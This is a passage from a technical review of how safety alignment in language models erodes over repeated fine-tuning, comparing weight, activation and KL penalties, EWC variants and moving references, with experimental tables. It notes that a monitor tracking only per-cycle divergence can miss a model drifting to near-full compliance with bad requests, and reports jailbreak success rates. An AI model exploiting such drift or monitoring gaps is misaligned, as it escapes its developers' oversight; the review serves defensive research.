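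If safety depends on a small part of the network, developers could protect that part and leave the rest free to change. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, tested SPPFT, an existing method that freezes the layers most important for safety. After an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on three ordinary tasks, an average of 20.2% of its answers to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 66.0% without a defence. Average task accuracy fell from 87.2% to 76.0%. Freezing those layers helped, but changes elsewhere still undid some of the refusals. The paper also cites Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) as evidence that safety-related representations are not linearly distinct from others, in which case there may be no separate set of directions to protect.

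Soligo and colleagues found that becoming broadly misaligned takes a smaller weight change than becoming misaligned on one subject. If that holds, a plain penalty on weight distance could favour broad misalignment, the worse of the two.

### Weight distance and output distance

The same distance in weights can correspond to very different changes in outputs. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a harmful request are 2.2 + 4θ₁ + 0.04θ₂, and the reference is at (0, 0), where it refuses 90% of the time. Three changes of almost exactly the same length have these effects:

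| Change in (θ₁, θ₂) | Weight distance | Refusal probability | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 14% | 1.45 |
| (0, −1) | 1.00 | 89.7% | 0.00007 |
| (0.01, −1) | 1.00 | 90% | 0 |

L2-SP penalizes all three almost equally. *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) compared distances between weights with distances between the functions that networks compute. The ratio of the two changed during training, so a fixed limit on weight distance does not correspond to a fixed limit on how much behaviour changes.

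*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi and colleagues) describes the safe region with the quadratic Fisher approximation behind EWC, but keeps the full matrix rather than only its diagonal. The updates that stay within a given loss of alignment then form an ellipsoid, which can be far longer in some directions than in others. In the example above, a limit of 0.001 nats allows a change of about 0.04 in θ₁ alone but 3.7 in θ₂ alone. A spherical limit small enough to protect refusals would rule out 99% of the safe range for θ₂.

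EWC approximates this ellipsoid, so it should protect alignment more efficiently than L2-SP. But the approximation holds only for small updates, and in *RL's Razor*, KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than even Fisher-weighted distance did.

### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues argue that neither weights nor activations (the values a network computes as it processes a prompt) are enough on their own. Consider a layer that multiplies its input h by weights W. To first order, its result changes by:

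W₀ · Δh + ΔW · h₀

A limit on the weight change ΔW does not constrain the first term, because the layer's input can still change. A penalty on activations constrains them only on the prompts used to compute it, so the changed weights could still have a large effect on other prompts.

If every weight stayed fixed, the activations for a given prompt would too, because a layer's input can change only if weights in earlier layers change. Activations can still change if the constraint covers only some weights or directions, or if small changes in many layers add up.

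Their method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), is partial in this way. To constrain the weights, it records the inputs to one matrix in each of several middle layers while the aligned model refuses harmful prompts. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of each update that would change the matrix's output for those inputs. This limits the direction of weight changes, but the weights can still move any distance in the remaining directions.

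To limit changes in activations, CWAC uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. CWAC selects 100 features associated with refusals and penalizes changes in them on harmful prompts. This penalty resembles hidden-state matching with a frozen reference, but it uses alignment prompts and leaves other features free to change.

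Peng, Zhang and colleagues tested each part separately on film reviews, news classification and school mathematics. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful answers to malicious prompts, then accuracy on the new task, both averaged from the published results for the three tasks. The paper's own average for the weight constraint on Llama 2, 17.8% harmful answers, does not match its results for the individual tasks.

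| Model | No constraint | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2 / 82.8 | 14.5 / 80.1 | 19.6 / 82.9 | 12.8 / 84.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2 / 84.4 | 17.1 / 81.0 | 19.7 / 80.5 | 10.9 / 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 / 83.9 | 19.2 / 82.2 | 31.9 / 82.1 | 23.8 / 86.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7 / 85.0 | 17.0 / 82.8 | 20.0 / 82.5 | 10.1 / 87.7 |

Each constraint alone removed at least half of the harmful answers. Combining them gave the safest average in three models, but in Mistral the weight constraint alone was safer on all three tasks. The Mistral result contradicts the paper's claim that the combination was safest in every model.

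The benefit of combining the constraints is also uncertain because results varied between runs. For Llama 2 trained on film reviews, the full method produced 9.9% harmful answers in the main experiment and 15.8% in the comparison of its parts, a difference as large as many of the gaps in the table. Using both constraints also gave higher task accuracy than using either one or neither, a surprising result that the paper does not convincingly explain.

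The weight constraint sharply reduced harmful answers without limiting how far the weights moved, which suggests that the direction of an update matters more than its size.

### Refusals and values

Most experiments on weight distance measured something much narrower than whether a model kept the values its developers wanted. A model can refuse harmful requests and still lack those values, which would also have to make it honest, keep it from flattering users and lead it to accept correction, including in situations that no test covers.

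| Work | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Peng, Chen and colleagues | Random noise and harmful fine-tuning | Refusal phrases; some general knowledge |
| Chen, Wei and colleagues | Random, worst-case and training directions | Safe responses to harmful requests; knowledge, mathematics and code |
| Anisimov and colleagues | Training inside a certified region | Safe actions or retained behaviour in small control tasks |
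| Bach and colleagues | Choice of training examples | Refusals, truthfulness and common sense |
| Peng, Zhang and colleagues | Weight and activation constraints | Harmful responses; task accuracy and instruction-following |

Even refusals are hard to measure accurately. When Peng, Chen and colleagues gave an unaligned Llama 2 model the aligned version's chat format, it sometimes repeated the safety instructions from its prompt. Their phrase detector counted these repetitions as refusals.

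Refusals can also change when the weights don't. Removing the default system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) lowered one Mistral model's VISAGE score from 74.1 to 20.8. Moving away from the reference sometimes helped against jailbreak prompts. Four of six worked on the original Llama 2 model, but some slightly perturbed versions of the model were considerably safer. A penalty that keeps a model close to its reference would also tend to preserve these weaknesses.

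The results from Bach and colleagues suggest that refusals and truthfulness do not always change together. They compared training on the examples with the smallest gradients to training on those with middling gradients. The two resulting versions of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model refused at similar rates, with attack success of 8.4% and 10.2%, but scored 50.2 and 42.5, respectively, on TruthfulQA.

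A better test of weight distance would move a model the same distance along several real training directions and measure honesty, sycophancy and acceptance of correction as well as refusals. Elcock and colleagues used a similarly broad set of measures for an output penalty, but none of the experiments on weight distance did.

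## What happens to the penalties over many update cycles?

A penalty that works for one update can fail in two ways when a developer repeats it. The first is a leak, where the model moves a little further from the original aligned checkpoint in each cycle until the total distance is large, although every update was small. The second is stiffening, where the penalties add up until the model can hardly learn anything new. Which of these happens depends mainly on what the developer does with the reference model between cycles.

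### Four ways to carry a weight penalty forward

Take a model with one weight, θ. The aligned checkpoint is at θ = 0, and the new data in every cycle favour θ = 1. Each cycle trains until it reaches the minimum of:

½(θ − 1)² + (9/2)(θ − reference)²

The penalty has nine times the curvature of the task loss, so a cycle moves the model a tenth of the way from the reference to the target.

When the reference is fixed at 0, every cycle has the same loss and therefore the same minimum, so the model reaches 0.1 in the first cycle and is still there after a hundred.

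Re-anchoring makes the latest version of the model the new reference after each cycle. Each cycle then covers a tenth of the remaining distance, so the model has covered 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the original distance after n cycles, or about 65% after ten.

A developer could instead keep every past version as a reference, with a separate penalty for each. In the second cycle, one penalty pulls toward 0 and another toward 0.1. The minimum is at (1 + 9 × 0 + 9 × 0.1)/(1 + 9 + 9) = 0.1, and the model stays there in later cycles. But the total stiffness grows by nine each cycle. If the tenth task depends on a different weight that has not yet moved, ten penalties hold that weight in place, and it moves only 1/91 of the way to its target.

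The last possibility is to move the reference but keep adding up the stiffness. In cycle t, the stiffness is 9t and the remaining distance is multiplied by 9t/(9t + 1). Over ten cycles, these factors multiply to 0.73, so the model has covered 27% of the distance.

| Method | Reference in cycle 10 | Total stiffness in cycle 10 | Distance covered after ten cycles | Progress on a new kind of task in cycle 10 |
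|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | Original | 9 | 10% | 1/10 |
| Re-anchoring | Version 9 | 9 | 65% | 1/10 |
| Stacked penalties | Original and versions 1 to 9 | 90 | 10% | 1/91 |
| Moved reference, summed stiffness | Version 9 | 90 | 27% | 1/91 |

Summing the stiffness greatly slows the leak but does not stop it. The model passes the halfway point in the seventh cycle with plain re-anchoring, but only after more than 300 cycles with summed stiffness.

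The example is a bad case for re-anchoring because every cycle pulls the model in the same direction. If the target were +1 or −1 at random each cycle, a re-anchored model would typically be only about 0.2 from the original after ten cycles. But some real pulls are probably consistent. Users who reward flattery this month are likely to reward it next month, and Ji and colleagues' elasticity account predicts a steady pull toward pretrained behaviour.

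### The same example with output penalties

Suppose a model complies with a bad request 1% of the time, and in each cycle the scorer rewards compliance by exactly β more than refusal. At the optimum for a single cycle, the odds of compliance are e ≈ 2.72 times the reference's odds. With a fixed reference, the model complies 2.7% of the time in every cycle. With re-anchoring, the odds grow by the same factor every cycle.

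| Cycle | Compliance, fixed reference | Compliance, re-anchored | Reverse KL from previous version, re-anchored (nats) | Reverse KL from original, re-anchored (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16.9% | 0.056 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 60.0% | 0.123 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 2.7% | 99.6% | 0.003 | 4.56 |

If the reference is reset to the latest model before each cycle and the reward r stays the same, the optimum after n cycles is the original distribution multiplied by exp(nr/β) and rescaled. Ten cycles at strength β therefore have the same optimum as a single update at β/10. Real training often stops short of the optimum, which would slow the drift from the original model.

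The divergence from the previous version is misleading here. It peaks at 0.123 nats in the fifth cycle and is almost zero by the tenth, when the model complies nearly every time. A developer who monitored only this number would conclude that the model had stabilized.

### What a fixed reference takes away

A fixed reference prevents the leak, but it also tends to undo what the model learned in earlier cycles. When the second update begins, the model already differs from the reference, so the penalty acts from the first step and opposes what the model learned in the first cycle as much as any other change.

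In an example with two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, each has a penalty of stiffness nine. Task A's loss, in the first cycle, is lowest at θ₁ = 1. Task B's loss, in the second, is lowest at θ₂ = 1 and does not depend on θ₁.

| Method | Position after task B (θ₁, θ₂) |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, data from B only | (0, 0.1) |
| Fixed reference, data from A and B | (0.1, 0.1) |
| Re-anchoring | (0.1, 0.1) |
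| Stacked penalties | (0.05, 0.053) |
| Moved reference, summed stiffness | (0.1, 0.053) |

When a later cycle trains only on data from task B, the penalty toward the fixed reference completely erases what the model learned from task A once training reaches the minimum. A penalty on outputs likewise erases any learned behaviour that its prompts elicit. For example, suppose the first cycle's reward raises the share of answers that state their units from 50% to 73%. If the second cycle's reward ignores units, the share returns to 50% at the second cycle's optimum.

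The remedy is to keep the earlier data or rewards and train on them again, but the result depends on how the developer combines them. In the compliance example, summing the rewards from ten cycles gives compliance a total advantage of 10β, and the model complies 99.6% of the time even with a fixed reference. Averaging the rewards keeps compliance at 2.7%, but a lesson that appeared in only one of the ten cycles then has a tenth of its original weight. A fixed reference therefore limits total drift only if the combined task loss doesn't grow with the number of cycles.

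### Why small KL budgets do not simply add

The total divergence after several updates is generally not the sum of their individual divergences. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic approximation behind EWC to the divergence between successive versions. Under this approximation, divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights, so ten equal changes in the same direction produce 100 times the divergence of one. If each update diverges by 0.01 nats, the total is 1 nat. The quadratic relationship is exact for a normal distribution whose mean shifts while its variance stays fixed. If the ten changes are at right angles to one another, as measured by the Fisher information, the total is the sum of the individual divergences, 0.1 nats. If half of them reverse the other half, it is zero.

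In the worst case, keeping the total below E nats over T cycles requires limiting each cycle to about E/T² nats. For a total of 0.01 nats over ten cycles, the limit would be about 0.0001 nats per cycle.

The bound that Jung and colleagues used limits the average rise in bad answers to √(KL/2), which is about 7 percentage points for 0.01 nats and 71 for 1 nat. The ten limits of 7 points add up to about 71 because changes in probability are additive and KL divergence is not.

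The quadratic formula is only approximate over long distances. In the compliance example, the ten divergences between successive versions sum to 0.49 nats, while the divergence from the original is 4.56 nats, about nine times as large.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also state that forgetting in one update is at most a constant times the KL divergence from the previous version, measured on the earlier tasks' prompts. The bound is reasonable just after the model has learned a task, when the loss on that task is near its minimum and therefore flat. Once further updates have moved the model off the minimum, the loss has a slope, so a small step changes the loss in proportion to the step's length but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the length squared. The bound may therefore not hold for an old behaviour such as alignment, even when each update stays within its budget.

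### The dispute over elastic weight consolidation

To learn a third task with EWC, Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose the stacked method from the example, which keeps the weights close to their values after each earlier task. It uses either two quadratic penalties or a single quadratic penalty equal to their sum.

Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that stacking penalties counts the early tasks more than once. Training on task B includes a penalty toward θ_A, the weights after task A, so the resulting weights, θ_B, are already a compromise between the two tasks. A penalty toward θ_B therefore includes the evidence from task A. Adding a penalty toward θ_A as well counts that evidence again and favours the oldest tasks.

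He repeated the Bayesian derivation for three tasks. After task B, the approximate log-probability of the weights has its peak at θ_B, and its curvature is the sum of the curvatures from A and B. The penalty for task C should then be:

½ · Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ_B,ᵢ)²

Huszár's method moves the reference after each task and sums the stiffnesses. Suppose the aligned model is at 0 with a stiffness of 9, and each later task has its optimum at 1 and adds only its own curvature of 1. Training on alignment and two tasks at once would put the model at 2/11, or 0.18. Huszár's method reaches the same point one task at a time, since (1 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.18. After ten tasks, both give 10/19, or 0.53. With stacked penalties, the model never gets beyond 0.1.

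Huszár's argument is correct if the aim is to reproduce joint training on all the data. A developer may instead want to preserve alignment. If alignment is the first task, a bias toward it is partly desirable, and the 53% movement given by Bayes' rule may be far too much. Huszár also points out that giving later tasks a larger λ can offset the bias, so experiments with tuned strengths may never reveal it.

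*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018), co-written by three of EWC's original authors, responded that Huszár had run no experiments and that the effect of moving the reference in a nonlinear network was unclear. It predicted that the model would remember older tasks less well, because no penalty would hold the weights near the values learned for those tasks, and reported a demonstration of this effect. It also noted that every earlier task's Fisher values would need recomputing at each new reference, which is infeasible.

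In the one-weight example, moving the reference loses no information because the losses are quadratic. In a network, the quadratic approximation gets worse as the model moves away from the aligned checkpoint, and a moved reference does not pull the model back toward that checkpoint. The earlier refusal examples, where the quadratic estimate was too low by a factor of 29, suggest that this could be serious for alignment.

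Schwarz and colleagues nevertheless adopted a moved reference, in a method called online EWC. It keeps one reference and one running set of importance values, and updates the values after each task:

F\*ₜ = γF\*ₜ₋₁ + Fₜ

The penalty in cycle t is centred on the previous cycle's weights and has stiffness γF\*ₜ₋₁. Because γ is less than 1, old importance values fade and the stiffness stops growing. If each task contributes 9 and γ is 0.9, the stiffness levels off at 81. The model in the first example would cover 33% of the distance in ten cycles, compared with 27% without fading.

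Schwarz and colleagues describe this fading as graceful forgetting, which makes room for new tasks in a model of limited size. They warn that EWC works poorly once a model runs out of capacity. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview of the field, likewise describes accumulated EWC penalties as very prone to over-constraining the weights. This may start later than in the one-weight example, because EWC only lightly penalizes changes to weights that no earlier task needed.

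Graceful forgetting has a drawback for alignment, which fades the most because it is the oldest task. With γ at 0.9, alignment's importance values have shrunk to 35% of their original size by the tenth cycle and make up only 6% of the total stiffness. A developer could exempt these values from fading, but the penalty would still be centred on the latest version of the model.

Saving storage is a weaker reason to move the reference than it seems, because stacked quadratic penalties don't require a separate set of reference weights and importance values for each cycle. The penalties add up to a single quadratic, centred on the average of the old references weighted by importance. Storing that centre and the summed importance values is enough for any number of cycles.

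*Progress & Compress* also changes where the penalty applies. A second network learns each new task without a penalty, using features from the main network. The main network then learns to match the second network's outputs, while online EWC protects what the main network learned earlier. Even if the second network solves a new task, the penalty can still prevent the main network from learning the solution.

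### How many cycles the experiments cover

Experiments on language models only partly address this question. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) followed small models through three updates. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained on six sets of human preferences in a row. The longest sequence is 100 tasks, in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Among the studies in the table, only the one by Bach and colleagues compares training with and without an explicit penalty for moving away from the original aligned model.

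| Work | Update cycles | Penalties compared | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paula and colleagues | 3 | None; they only measured KL from the original | Task accuracy and divergence |
| Bach and colleagues | 4 | KL from the original aligned model; EWC | Refusals, truthfulness, task accuracy |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 6 | EWC | Quality of answers on earlier preference tasks |
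| Chen, Zhu and colleagues | 8 | Self-distillation from a moving teacher | Accuracy on earlier tasks |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 100 | Output and weight penalties toward the previous version | Recall of memorized answers |

### Safety over four successive tasks

Bach and colleagues trained three aligned models on Dolly, then on school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, using low-rank adapters and one pass over each data set. The next table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the four checkpoints and three random seeds. O-LoRA gives each task its own adapter and discourages overlap between the adapters. The last row is Bach and colleagues' own method, which trains only on examples with moderate gradients.

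| Training | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| KL from the aligned model | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| O-LoRA | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Selected examples | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The fixed KL penalty made almost no difference to attack success. The same was true for the Llama model on a second set of harmful prompts, where attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time without a penalty and 27.7% with it. EWC halved attack success in the larger Qwen model, but on the second set of prompts, attack success against the Llama model was slightly higher with EWC (31.0%) than without it.

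This result is discouraging, but it is a weak test of a fixed reference. Bach and colleagues chose the KL penalty as a method that needs no safety data, so it did not directly protect answers to harmful requests. The penalty was also probably too weak to hold the models near their reference, since a strong enough one would usually have reduced learning more. Average task accuracy in the Llama model was 46.4% with the penalty and 46.5% without it, and in both Qwen models it was slightly higher with the penalty.

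Task order affected attack success more than the penalty did. In the Llama model, attack success with the KL penalty was 11.0% when medical questions came before mathematics and 43.6% when they came after. With EWC, the rates were 15.5% and 40.2%. A developer who tested a penalty on one sequence could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about another. The published rates are averages over checkpoints, so they don't show whether attack success rose steadily or jumped after one bad update.

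The mathematics scores show how a penalty toward a fixed reference affects skills learned earlier in the sequence. In the larger Qwen model, accuracy fell from 67% to 55% after medical training without the penalty and rose to 71% with it. In the smaller Qwen model, it fell from 77% to 44% without the penalty and from 74% to 48% with it. These models had already been trained to follow instructions and could probably do some school mathematics before the sequence began. If so, the pull toward the original model can help preserve that skill, but it would not help in the same way with a skill the original lacked.

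### Uneven drift in small models

Paula and colleagues show how drift grows when nothing restrains it. They trained three models, each with about one billion parameters, on 500 examples each of classifying central-bank statements, answering science questions and solving arithmetic problems. One adapter accumulated all the changes. After each task, they used a fixed set of prompts to measure the reverse KL divergence between the updated and original models' next-token distributions.

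| Model | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 |

The first two updates were a poor basis for predicting the third. In the Qwen model, the divergence fell slightly before rising almost ninefold. Arithmetic also caused the largest increase when it came first, so the size of the increase depended more on the task than on its place in the sequence.

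All three models got worse at the arithmetic task after training on it, and the Gemma model's accuracy fell by 21 points to 14%. The training answers were bare numbers, which may have taught the models to skip their working. If so, part of the large measured divergence reflects a change in answer format, because the models now begin with a digit instead of an explanation.

Across all 18 checkpoints from two task orders, higher KL divergence correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68). The correlation was strong in the original order (−0.85) and weak in the reverse order (−0.29). Paula and colleagues therefore recommend KL for monitoring drift, but not yet as a threshold for stopping or reversing an update. They did not test refusals.

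### Learning several preferences in sequence

In *LifeAlign*, each new task is a form of alignment. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on six data sets that cover instruction-following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. In each cycle, the model went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization. A language-model judge scored the answers. The final score in this table is the average over all six tasks, and the last column gives the average change on the first five tasks since the model learned them.

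| Training | Final score | Change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequence | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay of old examples | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six tasks at once | 57.0 | – |

EWC lost more on earlier tasks than plain sequential training did, but it finished higher because it scored higher immediately after each task (56 on average, against 47). Over these six cycles, there is no sign that the accumulating penalties made new tasks harder to learn.

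LifeAlign combines replay with two changes to the updates. During training, it multiplies the loss for each pair of answers by (1 − p)², where p is the model's estimated probability that the preferred answer is better. A pair the model already ranks correctly with 90% confidence gets a weight of 0.01, so training concentrates on pairs the model has not learned or has forgotten. After training, it removes minor components of the adapter's change, then halves the part that lies along the directions of earlier updates.

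The changes made after training, on their own, reduced the loss on earlier tasks from 7.0 points to almost nothing, while the new loss function alone reduced it to 4.5. Halving the overlap would also partly limit a leak. If ten updates were each trained toward the same change, the total would be 5.5 times the first change instead of ten times. By the quadratic formula, shifts of 0.01 nats would then total about 0.3 nats instead of 1.

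These results concern preferences learned during the sequence of tasks and don't show whether the model kept the alignment it had before the first task. Direct preference optimization includes a reference model, which Li, Zhou and colleagues call "unadapted". But every sequential method in the comparison used this kind of training, and the main experiments did not vary the reference or its strength.

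### Eight tasks and a hundred tasks

Replaying material from earlier tasks can reteach what a model would otherwise lose as the penalty pulls it back toward a fixed reference. Chen, Zhu and colleagues keep prompts from earlier tasks, have the latest version of the model answer them, and add the best answers to the next task's training data. On a sequence of eight tasks, with a replay set 1% as large as each new data set, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model lost an average of 2.3 points on earlier tasks. It lost 4.3 points when the replay set used the original training answers instead, and 13.9 with no replay.

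The same study also tested SDFT, whose teacher is updated along with the student. SDFT lost only 1.0 point on earlier tasks, but its final accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 65.5% for the replay method. Much of the difference came from summarizing meetings, where SDFT scored 28 and the replay method scored 64. A model can therefore show low forgetting over a long sequence partly because it never learned some of the tasks well.

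Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested a much longer sequence, with 100 successive sets of questions and answers to memorize. They compared three ways of tying each update to the previous version of the model: matching its outputs on the new task's text, penalizing changes to important weights, and training on text generated by the previous version. They also compared using one adapter for all the tasks with merging each finished adapter into the main weights before starting a new one.

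After all 100 tasks, models trained without any protection retained 1.2% of the answers, averaged over three data sets. The best single mechanism reached 8.1%, and combining all three mechanisms with merged adapters reached 34.9%. Replay and merging helped most. Output matching added an average of 4 to 6 percentage points, depending on the data set, and the weight penalty added between 0.3 and 6.3. The models still learned each new task almost perfectly, so the low scores came from forgetting rather than a reduced ability to learn.

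Merging adapters creates a problem for the weight penalty. Each new adapter starts with fresh values, but the penalty still uses importance values and references from the old adapter, whose entries had different functions. This may explain why the penalty worked less well with merged adapters on the data set of random symbols, one of the three data sets.

The researchers also measured how many later tasks it took for recall of a task to fall by half. It took one or two without protection and 19 to 32 with the full combination, and recall kept declining after that. If recall halved every 32 tasks, about 11% of the original would remain after 100. Isolated facts may be easier to lose than a broad habit such as refusing harmful requests, so this rate may not apply to alignment. But models trained with every method also lost substantial accuracy on general mathematics and knowledge tests, which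 measure abilities the model had before the sequence began.

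## Should the reference stay fixed or move?

A fixed reference limits total drift, but it also penalizes useful change and tends to undo what the model learned in earlier update cycles. Several research groups have let the reference follow the trained model instead, and they report better results. These groups wanted to improve on their starting models, though, whereas a developer updating an aligned model also has behaviour to preserve.

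### Copying or blending the model into the reference

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for each pair of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l is −ln σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m is a margin:

m = β · [ln(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))]

The margin m starts at zero and grows as the current model favours the preferred response more than the reference does. The gradient for a pair is proportional to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to about 0.05 at m = 3, so a pair has little further influence once the model has moved well beyond the reference on it.

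Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference during this training. Their method, TR-DPO (TR stands for "trust region"), has two versions. The hard version copies the trained weights into the reference every τ steps. The soft version blends them in at every step:

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref

Copying the model's weights into the reference returns every margin to zero, so all the pairs regain their full influence. This is meant to reduce overoptimization, in which a model's answers get worse as it moves away from the reference. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which shifts probability to text outside the training data. In a toy problem with nine possible sequences, ordinary DPO caused this shift, and both versions of TR-DPO reduced it.

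The main test used Llama 3 models with eight billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of a baseline model, and the table gives the percentage of wins, corrected for length. IPO and KTO are related methods that also compare the model with a reference.

| Method | Base model: fixed | Soft | Hard | Instruct model: fixed | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
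| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

A moving reference did better in every comparison in the table, but the table probably overstates the advantage. The fixed-reference scores come from another group's paper. The moving-reference scores use α = 0.8 and τ = 32, the best settings for DPO and IPO among those Gorbatovski and colleagues tried with the base model on the same benchmark. At α = 0.1 or 0.2, DPO scored slightly lower than with a fixed reference. The largest gains came from settings close to those where training became unstable, which happened at α = 0.9 or τ below 16. DPO also gained only about three points on the stronger Instruct model, compared with about nine on the base model.

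Results on older Pythia models were less regular. On dialogue data, KTO with a reset every 512 steps won 40.4% of comparisons with ordinary KTO and lost 33.6%. With a reset every 1,024 steps, it won 11.8% and lost 79.0%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the published data size and batch size imply a run of about 573 steps, so τ = 512 gives only one reset. By then the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak. The largest model trained with KTO and this reset still beat its fixed-reference version by 50.8% to 34.2%. One late reset seems unlikely to produce such a large margin, and variation between training runs may explain part of it.

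### What an averaged reference penalizes

The soft version of TR-DPO changes its reference quickly, despite its name. At α = 0.6, the setting for the Pythia models, the starting weights directly make up only 1% of the reference after five steps. If the model moves steadily in one direction, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps. The lag is two-thirds of a step at α = 0.6 and 99 steps at α = 0.01, a value at the slow end of the range for the teacher in Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning.

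A penalty toward such an average therefore depends on the model's recent speed rather than its distance from the start. A model that moves at half the speed for twice as long ends up in the same place but incurs a smaller penalty along the way. An average can smooth out sudden changes, but it gives little protection against slow drift.

In reinforcement learning, *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) also uses a moving average of the model as the reference for the KL penalty. It then merges several separately trained models and moves the result part of the way back toward the starting weights. This last step pulls the model toward a fixed point, which the moving average does not do.

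### Resetting when learning stalls

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe ProRL, an approach to long reinforcement learning runs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction-following. The objective included a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001).

They found that, as training went on, the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates. In some runs, the divergence spiked and progress stopped. They responded with a hard reset, which replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the model and clears the optimizer's saved state. They mainly used it when validation scores dropped or levelled off.

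| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task; about 8,000 tokens of context | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset; otherwise the same set-up | Scores improved again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following | The model began to repeat answers without stopping |
| 4–5 | Lower reward for responses that don't end properly | Responses got shorter; gains later levelled off |
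| 6–7 | 32 responses per prompt instead of 16; two hard resets | Scores and response length rose |
| 8 | About 16,000 tokens of context; 16 responses | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

By the end, average scores had risen by 14 to 25 percentage points in mathematics, programming, science and instruction-following, and by 55 points on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the required answer format, which the original model had consistently failed to follow.

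The second run is the best evidence for resets, because the tasks and settings stayed the same. When Liu and colleagues extended the first run without a reset, its programming score dropped sharply. But the reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which could have restored stability on its own. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of one nat adds only 0.0001 to the loss, so it is unclear how strongly the old reference was constraining the model. A run that reset only the optimizer would help separate the two effects.

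### Resetting at a KL threshold

A program, rather than a researcher, can decide when to move the reference. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) train with DPO in stages that go from easier to harder examples. Every 100 steps, the program estimates the current model's KL divergence from the reference over the last 100 batches. If the estimate exceeds a threshold δ, the current model becomes the new reference.

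They tried three thresholds on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten, and Arena-Hard gives a win rate on difficult requests.

| δ | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8.42 | 40.1% |
| 0.05 | 8.48 | 41.2% |
| 0.10 | 8.35 | 39.2% |

The middle value did best, but its lead over the lower one is close to the variation between random seeds. The experiments also did not include the full method with a fixed reference. The closest comparison is a control that used the same staged training but assigned examples to stages at random. It scored 8.08 and 34.5%, slightly below ordinary DPO at 8.15 and 35.2%, so a moving reference alone does not seem to explain the gains. This also makes TR-DPO's large improvements look less general.

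The rule is awkward for alignment because a large divergence, which might be a reason to inspect the model or pull it back, triggers a reset that cancels the pull. By the quadratic approximation, ten resets at 0.05 nats each could leave the model about 5 nats from the original if all the changes went in the same direction.

### A proof that a fixed reference can be slow

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for moving the reference. It uses coverage, C, to measure how likely a model is to find a best response. C is the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of a best response, so lower values are better. If that probability is 20% on every prompt, C is 5.

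Good coverage at the start can deteriorate during training. Suppose a model has three possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Probability | Change in score per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | +0.027 |
| B | 0.95 | 70% | +0.060 |
| C | 0 | 10% | −0.087 |

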